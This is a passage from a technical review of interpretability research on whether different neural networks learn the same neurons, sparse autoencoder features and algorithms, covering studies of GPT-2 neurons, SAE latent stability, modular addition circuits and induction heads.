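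In the deeper layers, even unrestricted linear maps predicted poorly. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different features there or whether the fitting procedure had failed. A failed match therefore does not prove that a neuron is specific to one network, though some neurons may be.

### Rosetta Neurons

Li and colleagues' networks differed only in their starting weights. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight vision models that also differ in architecture and task. Five process existing images, and of these, two were trained with class labels or captions and three without either. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers.

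The researchers had a GAN generate 1,600 images and fed them to the other models. A neuron's activation map records how strongly it responds at each position in an image. The researchers resized these maps to a common grid and correlated them across all images and positions. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five best matches. To find matches across several models, they kept the GAN neurons that had a partner in every one of those models and grouped near-duplicates.

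This typically yielded about 50 shared concepts for a given set of models and images, including noses, ears, outlines and the colour red. The researchers could also search for an input to the GAN that lowered a chosen neuron's activation. The resulting images lacked the corresponding object, such as the beer in a glass, which supports the researchers' interpretation of these neurons.

Correlation was sometimes misleading. In one photograph-like image of a dog, a matched pair of neurons activated where the tongue would normally be, even though no tongue was visible. The neurons may have learned the surroundings of a tongue as well as the tongue. The method also has no fixed standard for a good match, since the most strongly correlated pair in any two models always counts as a match. The number of matches is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many would occur by chance.

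### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons, with a baseline for comparison, in five versions of the language model GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in the first version, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

With tens of thousands of candidate neurons, some correlations will be high by chance or because both models respond to common properties of text. The researchers therefore multiplied the neuron activations in each layer of the other models by a random matrix, which approximates a rotation. The result contains almost the same information, but its axes are arbitrary. If individual neurons had no special role, they should match no better than these random axes.

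A neuron's excess correlation is

mean best correlation with real neurons − mean best correlation with mixed neurons.

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the other four models have correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80, averaging 0.80. If its best matches in the mixed layers average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 universal, so this one would qualify.

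Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium.

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally activate strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Many belong to recognisable families:

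| Family | What activates the neurons |
|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or word fragment, mostly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous-token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text, whatever the token is |
| Syntax | Grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms |
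| Semantic | Topics or contexts, such as medical writing or places in Canada |

For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one alphabet neuron passed the cut-off. Some features had several near-duplicate neurons, and 105 neurons responded to the marker that begins a text, so there were fewer distinct features than universal neurons.

Other universal neurons are easier to recognise by their effects on the output. One raises the probability of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the probability of an opening bracket. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote particular tokens became more common after about the middle layer, while neurons that suppress them dominated at the very end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Models can therefore distribute roles across layers similarly even if few of their individual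 neurons match.

### When universal neurons appear and whether they matter

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT-2 small during training. They used the same measure with 5 million tokens and tried three cut-offs:

| Cut-off for excess correlation | 25% of training | 50% of training | 75% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
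| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the universal neurons seem to form before the first of these checkpoints, so the study shows slow growth after that point more than it shows how they emerge. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers. The table also shows how much the answer depends on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one.

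Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which substantially changed the models' predictions. They report that doing the same to all the other neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean that the models would work almost as well without about 95% of their neurons, which is surprising enough to need replication.

The damage was also far greater in the first layer than in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so removing them might do more damage whether or not other models have similar neurons. Comparing them with non-universal neurons of similar weight in the same layer would be more informative.

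### Larger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) extended the search for Rosetta Neurons to language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to about five billion. They compared models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and counted a pair of neurons only if each was the other's best match.

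The number of shared neurons grew roughly as N⁰·⁵ to N⁰·⁷, where N is the number of neurons in the model. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, and the same was true of trained networks when the researchers shuffled the inputs of one model. Allowing more than one best match raised the counts, but they still grew more slowly than N.

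Whether this counts as convergence depends on the measure. Larger models have more neurons in common, but a smaller proportion of their neurons have counterparts. This result supports Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the proportion of universal neurons falls with model size, although the two studies use different criteria.

Shared neurons were also more specialised in larger Pythia models, where they responded more often to code and mathematics relative to how common these were in the text, even though all the models had the same training data. In one test, a single shared neuron picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart scored only 0.09. The test compared one selected neuron of each kind, so it doesn't show how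 selective most shared neurons are.

Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share by competition for neurons. They rank features by importance, with the importance of the rth feature proportional to r⁻ᵝ and β greater than 1. A network has a limited budget, proportional to N, for isolating features in single neurons. If sᵣ measures how well it isolates feature r, the best allocation maximises

Σ r⁻ᵝ log(1 + sᵣ).

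The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings diminishing returns. At the optimum, the last unit of budget brings the same benefit for every feature that receives any, so r⁻ᵝ/(1 + sᵣ) is constant. This gives

1 + sᵣ = (r₀/r)ᵝ,

where r₀ is the rank beyond which features receive nothing. The total budget needed grows in proportion to r₀ᵝ, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features isolated well enough to match across models grows at the same rate. With β = 2, a network with four times as many neurons has twice as many matches, and their share halves. The most important features also become better isolated, which fits the finding that shared neurons are more selective in larger models.

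The account assumes that separately trained networks have the same ranked features. It therefore shows how a shrinking share of matching neurons is compatible with universal features, but not that features are universal. The researchers also did not measure β independently of the trend it explains.

### Why few matching neurons can hide many shared features

Because of superposition, a feature does not always have its own neuron. InceptionV1 has a car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A search for matching neurons might find the car feature in the earlier layer and miss it in the later one, although the network represents it in both.

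Suppose model A has 16 neurons, each representing a different one of 16 independent features with equal variance. Model B also has 16 neurons, but each combines all 16 features with weights of +¼ or −¼, in patterns that are perpendicular to one another. Every neuron in A has a correlation of 0.25 or −0.25 with every neuron in B, so no pair would pass a cut-off of 0.5. But the two models represent the same features, and a rotation (or reflection) converts one model's activations into the other's.

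The 1–5% figure for universal neurons in GPT-2 therefore measures how often models give the same feature its own neuron. The models could share far more features than this, but the result doesn't show that they do, since neurons would also fail to match if the models had learned different things. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with learned dictionaries, which can separate features that share neurons.

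## Features found by sparse autoencoders across models and runs

Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion to compare learned dictionaries instead of neurons raises two questions that researchers often conflate: whether two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model find the same latents, and whether SAEs trained on different models do. The first answer is needed to interpret the second. If two dictionaries for one model share only 40% of their latents, a 40% match between two models is no evidence that the models differ.

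### Two dictionaries for one model

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each latent activates, and its decoder holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B each had 131,072 latents, of which 30% were shared. Those trained on Pythia-160M each had 32,768 latents, of which 42% were shared.

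Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

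The design of the SAE affects how many latents match between runs. Earlier studies matched over 90% of latents between runs on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and a penalty on the sum of activations. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each input, and found them less stable across runs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on text embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m for each value of k. Both studies matched only decoder directions, again with a cut-off of 0.7, and Lim and colleagues required a match in both of the other runs.

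| Activations from | Latents | k | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | 32 | 91.8% |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 64 | 64% |
| Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 128 | 56% |
| Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 256 | 3% |

The share of matching latents falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises from 470 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that a small dictionary has room only for the most common features, which every run finds, while a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. As evidence, they found that about 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent dictionaries had counterparts in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. They also proved that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, a nearly optimal dictionary recovers the most common features under certain conditions.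 However, the theorem guarantees recovery for only a shrinking fraction of the dictionary as it grows. In the table, k also doubled along with the last increase in width, so width may not explain the whole drop in the share of matching latents.

The collapse at k = 256 is probably due to poor training as well as the seed, since only 21% of those latents activated at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. Even among these, only about 16% were stable. Both Lim and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased stability, so some of the measured instability comes from stopping training early.

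A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike. Google DeepMind started every SAE from the same seed in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose suspect this explains another team's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of those models.

### What the unstable latents contribute

An unstable latent, one that rarely recurs across training runs, may matter little to the model's predictions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent's direction recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to this average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

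The unstable latents activated less than half as often as the stable ones, and automatic descriptions more often linked them to word fragments or punctuation. To test how much each group mattered, the researchers set some latents to zero, choosing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the unstable latents' lower frequency. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

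Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues found a similar imbalance in three small language models (*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, 2026). They ranked latents by energy, defined as their average squared activation. The weakest latents, which together had about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between runs, while the strongest, with about half the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

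Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions lie in much the same subspace in every run. SAEs can recover the same subspace with different latents. For example, suppose the activations fill a plane, and one SAE has three latents whose directions are 120° apart. Every point in the plane is then a non-negative combination of at most two of these directions. A second SAE with these directions rotated by 60° reconstructs the plane equally well, but none of its latents has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the first.

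In GPT-2 this subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the 768 available, so some overlap between runs is bound to occur. Lim and colleagues also found that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur than isolated ones. This is unexpected under this explanation, because a crowded region should give each run more freedom to choose different directions.

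### Direction, activation and effect

The studies above mostly match latents by direction, but two latents with the same direction can activate on different inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can be completely independent, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, one SAE might have a latent for dogs in stories and another a latent for dogs in veterinary manuals. These latents can have a cosine similarity of 1 but never activate together. Conversely, if two properties always occur together, one SAE's latent for the first property and another SAE's latent for the second can have perpendicular directions but identical activations.

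The effect on the model's output depends on both. If the later layers act as a linear map, then

similarity of effect = similarity of activation × cosine between the directions after the map.

If the activation similarity is 0.8 and the transformed cosine is 0.5, the similarity of effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The formula leaves out the original cosine because later layers can change the angle between two directions, so even perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output.

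One-to-one matching also fails when a latent splits. Suppose a latent in one SAE corresponds to four in another, which are active on different inputs and each carry a quarter of the original's energy. Each has an activation similarity of √¼ = 0.5 with the original, so none passes a cut-off of 0.7, although together they do everything the original does. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let each latent divide its weight among several partners.

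Latents that match in direction across runs often match in activation too. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of stable latents on Pythia-70m had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best match in another run, and at most 0.03 with those of their second-best match.

The effects of removing a latent are harder to reproduce. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested them on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted a latent's contribution from one layer, ran the rest of the model, and then did the same with the latent's match from another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. Only one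 pair passed among thousands of controls, which used random directions, SAEs trained on noise, or shuffled matches.

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed the test. The reason is mostly visible at the edited layer. The relative difference between what the two latents add there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ the similarity of their activations, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. If r is 1 and both c and ρ are 0.9, the difference is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25. Two small mismatches can therefore add up to a failure. This formula predicted the result of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs.

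Li also tried to reproduce each effect with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE. At layer 6, this raised the number of successes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. This limits what one can infer from shared subspaces, since a latent's direction may lie in the span of another dictionary whose latents do not activate at the right times to replace it. But Li tested image models, and the SAEs at layer 6 had hundreds of active latents per image patch, so language models may behave differently.

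### Matching latents between models

Two models have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so researchers cannot compare their latents' directions directly. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran both models on the same text and paired each latent in one with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then compared the geometry of the paired decoder directions using SVCCA and RSA. These measures usually compare representations of matched inputs, but here they compared matched latents.

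For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. RSA was only 0.195, but still above the random baseline of less than 0.001. The directions therefore span similar subspaces, but the distances between them agree much less closely. Groups of latents for related words, such as emotions or dates, also usually matched better than chance.

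These scores describe only the minority of latents that remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left 10–30% of the pairs. The filtering removes bad matches, but it also selects latents that respond to some of the same words. The random baseline shows that the correct pairing matters, but it doesn't show that most latents in either dictionary have a counterpart.

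Wang and colleagues kept all the latents and included a comparison for each source of disagreement. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens. They then repeated the search with another Pythia model and with a second set of SAEs on the original one:

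| Pythia-160M latents compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on the Mamba model | 0.74 |

Most of the gap between the average and 1 appears even when both sets of SAEs are trained on the same model. Using a separately trained Pythia model for one set lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02. The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because the Mamba model has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidate matches. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no correspondence.

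The value of 0.81 does not contradict the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. It is an average correlation, not a share of latents above a cut-off, and several latents could have the same match, even in different layers. The SAEs also used the more stable kind of sparsity penalty.

More than 30% of Pythia latents had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, but latents with correlations close to 1 typically responded to single tokens, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of these pairs responded to the same theme but differed in which examples activated them most. A high average correlation may therefore reflect latents for single tokens more than latents for abstract concepts. Matching latents also tended to occur at similar relative depths in the two models.

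Larger dictionaries gave a less favourable result. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had a match with a correlation of at least 0.5. Their comparison across seeds included only SAEs with up to 32,768 latents and compared their directions rather than their correlations, so it cannot show how much of the mismatch comes from the SAEs and how much from the models.

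### One rotation for a whole dictionary

Another test is to apply an SAE to a model it was not trained on. McCann trained an SAE on one of the nine Pythia-70m runs and used it to reconstruct the activations of the other eight. From the third layer onwards, the explained variance was negative, meaning the reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation.

McCann then fitted a single Procrustes rotation between each pair of models at each layer and rotated the activations before applying the SAE. The explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

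Good reconstruction does not require shared features, though. In a smaller transformer that McCann studied, the SAE explained 0.94–0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, almost as much as it explained in the activations themselves. In a more informative test on Pythia-70m, McCann compared each latent's activations on the original model with its activations on another model for the same text. The average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and only 0.25–0.44 after it. Rotation therefore aligns the overall distribution of activations much better than it aligns individual latents.

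Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Without any rotation, at least 99% of latents in the middle layers had a counterpart in another seed's SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average was above 0.9. But the fitted rotations looked random, and after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among a few thousand unrelated directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. This could happen if the SAEs all started from the same random weights and changed little during training, but that is a guess.

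### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Researchers can avoid matching features by training one dictionary for several models. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced this kind of dictionary, called a universal SAE, for vision models in 2025. For each batch of inputs, one randomly chosen model's encoder computes the latents, and a separate decoder for each model reconstructs that model's activations from them. Each latent therefore has one index shared by all the models and a decoder direction in each model.

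In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) developed a version for language models and trained it on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Because these models tokenise text differently, the researchers first aligned spans of text that ended at the same point for all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, the four encoders vote on which latents to use, and in the other half one randomly chosen model determines the latents for all four. The loss penalises errors in reconstructing both a model's own activations and another model's.

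With latents selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary still explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. The activations of its latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of latents matched afterwards between separate SAEs. For a given piece of text, the four models had on average 59 of their 128 selected latents in common.

Joint training favours such agreement. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more latent. A property that only model A represents would reduce A's error by 1.5, while a property that both A and B represent would reduce each model's error by 1. An SAE trained on A alone would learn the first property, but a joint SAE would learn the second, because it reduces the total error by 2 instead of 1.5. The finished dictionary would not show that the first property had been left out. Requiring all models to use the same selection of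 latents also guarantees some correlation between their activations.

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with SPARC, an earlier joint method, and their results show the effect of selecting latents jointly across models. SPARC's latents correlated more strongly across models than SharedSAE's when all the models contributed to the selection, but less strongly when latents were selected separately for each model. For Gemma 3, the variance explained by SPARC fell from 0.63 to 0.25 when the other models did not contribute.

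Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly encourages models to choose the same latents and activate them to similar degrees, which are two of their three criteria for sharing. The loss did not include the third criterion, that a latent has the same meaning in each model. Descriptions of latents transferred between models, but scores for the latents' functional roles correlated only moderately, at about 0.5.

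They also froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention with a different mechanism in most of its layers, reached 97% of the explained variance of its own dedicated SAE. The dictionary is therefore useful beyond the original four models. The result is weaker evidence that Qwen3.5-2B had already learned the same features, because training fitted its encoder to the latents the original models selected and let its decoder assign those latents any directions. Attaching an untrained model in the same way would show how much of the agreement fitting alone can produce.

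## Whether different models use the same algorithm

Two models can represent the same features but combine them in different ways. To find out whether they do, researchers have to work out each model's computation step by step, which is easiest in small networks trained on narrow tasks. The most closely studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12.

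### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks trained on modular addition often place the numbers around a circle. On a clock face, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to compute the answer from these positions.

The Clock adds the angles. The sum of 240° and 180° is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. Since the network has only the coordinates of each point, it needs identities such as

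cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which involve multiplying one input by the other. Attention makes this possible.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, so the answer is again 2. ReLU neurons can double an angle without multiplication, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Here the midpoint has coordinates (−0.75, −0.43), and the two coordinates of the doubled angle are roughly

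|−0.75| − |−0.43| = 0.32 and (|−0.75 − 0.43| − |−0.75 + 0.43|)/√2 = 0.61.

The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, which is closer to 2 than to any other number.

Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 0 and 6 and 1 and 7 have different sums, 6 and 8, but both have their midpoint at the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, or frequencies. If consecutive numbers are 60° apart, for example, 0 and 6 fall on the same point. Zhong and colleagues studied a Pizza network that added modulo 59. It got 32.8% of sums right when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three.

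This weakness also helps to tell the two algorithms apart. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the score for a candidate answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Only the Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart a and b are. For single circles in the Pizza network, the second formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the first.

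To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers that differed in how much their attention depended on the input. One-layer networks with constant attention learned the Pizza, and those with ordinary attention mostly learned the Clock. The switch from one algorithm to the other was sharp, and wider networks needed more input-dependent attention to learn the Clock. But only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed the researchers' strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left their algorithms for future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

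### One template for both

*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes that the Clock occurs in practice. Before the ReLU, a typical neuron in the first hidden layer computes approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If the phases φ and φ′ are equal for every neuron with the same frequency, these neurons depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the Pizza algorithm. The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and found that the phases were usually nearly equal in transformers with either kind of attention. Even the Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues had this structure.

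This is good evidence that the first hidden layers are alike, but the networks' outputs still differed. Zhong and colleagues had scored networks from 0 to 1 on how little the output depends on the distance between a and b. Their example networks scored 0.85 for the Clock and 0.17 for the Pizza. A fourth architecture, which passes the two numbers' embeddings to the hidden layer side by side, learned a four-dimensional torus instead of a flat disc. The researchers count this as the same family of shapes because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

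*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a more abstract description based on the Chinese remainder theorem. With this theorem, addition modulo 12 can be split into addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4. For example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The numbers below 12 with remainder 2 modulo 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 modulo 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the sum is 2 modulo 12.

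Similarly, each neuron in the network activates only for some answers. If the neuron's frequency shares a factor with the modulus, these answers can form exact remainder classes, or cosets. Otherwise, they lie close together on the neuron's circle and form what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The network singles out one answer by combining several frequencies.

They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 59, their bound implies that four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies in trained Clock, Pizza and simpler networks followed this trend.

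At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. But the more general description predicts less, so whether the two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on what one wants to predict. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. One can predict this difference from the distinction between Clock and Pizza, but not from the template they share.

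### Groups in general

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each one. Another example is the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, in a different sense from a network's representation of an input, and call the basic ones irreducible representations, or irreps. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each candidate c by

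trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹,

which is largest for the correct answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But when they trained 50 networks on the group of reorderings of five objects, networks with different seeds learned different irreps, and different numbers of them. They called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a general method, and against strong universality, in which they also share specific features and circuits.

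Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the simplest irrep, which records whether a reordering is even or odd, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, the neurons tested whether the answer belonged to a coset, such as all reorderings that move the first object to fifth place. The two inputs to such a neuron cancel if and only if the answer is in the coset. Twenty-five of these tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any reordering.

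If only cancellation matters, the sign of a non-zero sum should make no difference. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU, which discards negative sums, with the absolute value. Accuracy remained perfect and the error fell, which the matrix algorithm does not predict. They also showed that most of the evidence for that algorithm fits a coset-based explanation equally well. For instance, the score that the matrix algorithm predicts for a candidate answer correlates with the number of cosets the candidate shares with the correct answer.

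The two accounts may describe different aspects of one structure. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the networks' weights contain small sets of vectors, such as the corners of a tetrahedron. The matrices of an irrep rearrange the vectors within each set. The researchers tested this explanation by using it to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, three times faster than trying every input. Among networks trained on reorderings of five objects, 45% had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%. For the rest, either the explanation is incomplete or the method of proof is too weak. The researchers could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

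*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later explained why the components vary. It proved that in two-layer networks whose neurons square their input, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep and its complex conjugate. In groups where the order of composition does not matter, such as modular addition, each neuron settles on the irrep that is strongest in it at random initialisation. All non-trivial irreps are equally likely, so a wide enough network should learn all of them, while smaller networks may learn different subsets. The order in which networks learn the irreps is less arbitrary, at least in the similar networks studied in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), where it depends on how the input encodes the group's elements.

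### Induction heads

The best-documented circuit that recurs across language models is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again. A previous-token head in an early layer has already recorded, in the representation of "Curie", that the preceding word was "Marie". An induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend from the second "Marie" to "Curie", and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

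*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that researchers widely accept that previous-token heads form in many transformers. The study also examined the weights that determine where the heads attend and what they copy, so its evidence covers the circuit as well as the attention patterns. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists other heads that recur in several models, including successor heads, which continue sequences such as the days of the week, but it describes the overall evidence for universal circuits as mixed.

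Models with similar features can still use different circuits. Transformers and Mamba models have many similar features, but *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that transformers and state space models, the class that includes Mamba, differ substantially in how they retrieve information from earlier in a prompt.

### The same task in different model families

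*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters judge which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads supplied the relevant information. In other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters at a time. Xu gave them four tasks:

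- **Indirect object.** Complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Later year.** Give an end year that comes after the start year.
- **Next item.** Continue a sequence of days, months or numbers.
- **Binding.** Recall which of two people lives in which city.

For each task, Xu looked for heads with attention patterns that seemed relevant and replaced their outputs with an average. As a control, Xu did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table gives the most important group of heads Xu identified for each task, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing it:

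| Task | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token (−82) | Subject-suppressing (−32) | Name-copying (−18) |
| Later year | Attending to start year (−69) | No group with a clear effect on accuracy | Previous-token (−6) |
| Next item | Attending to current item (−38) | Attending to current item (−81) | Previous-token (−58) |
| Binding | Mostly induction (−16) | Previous-token (−32) | Previous-token (−38) |

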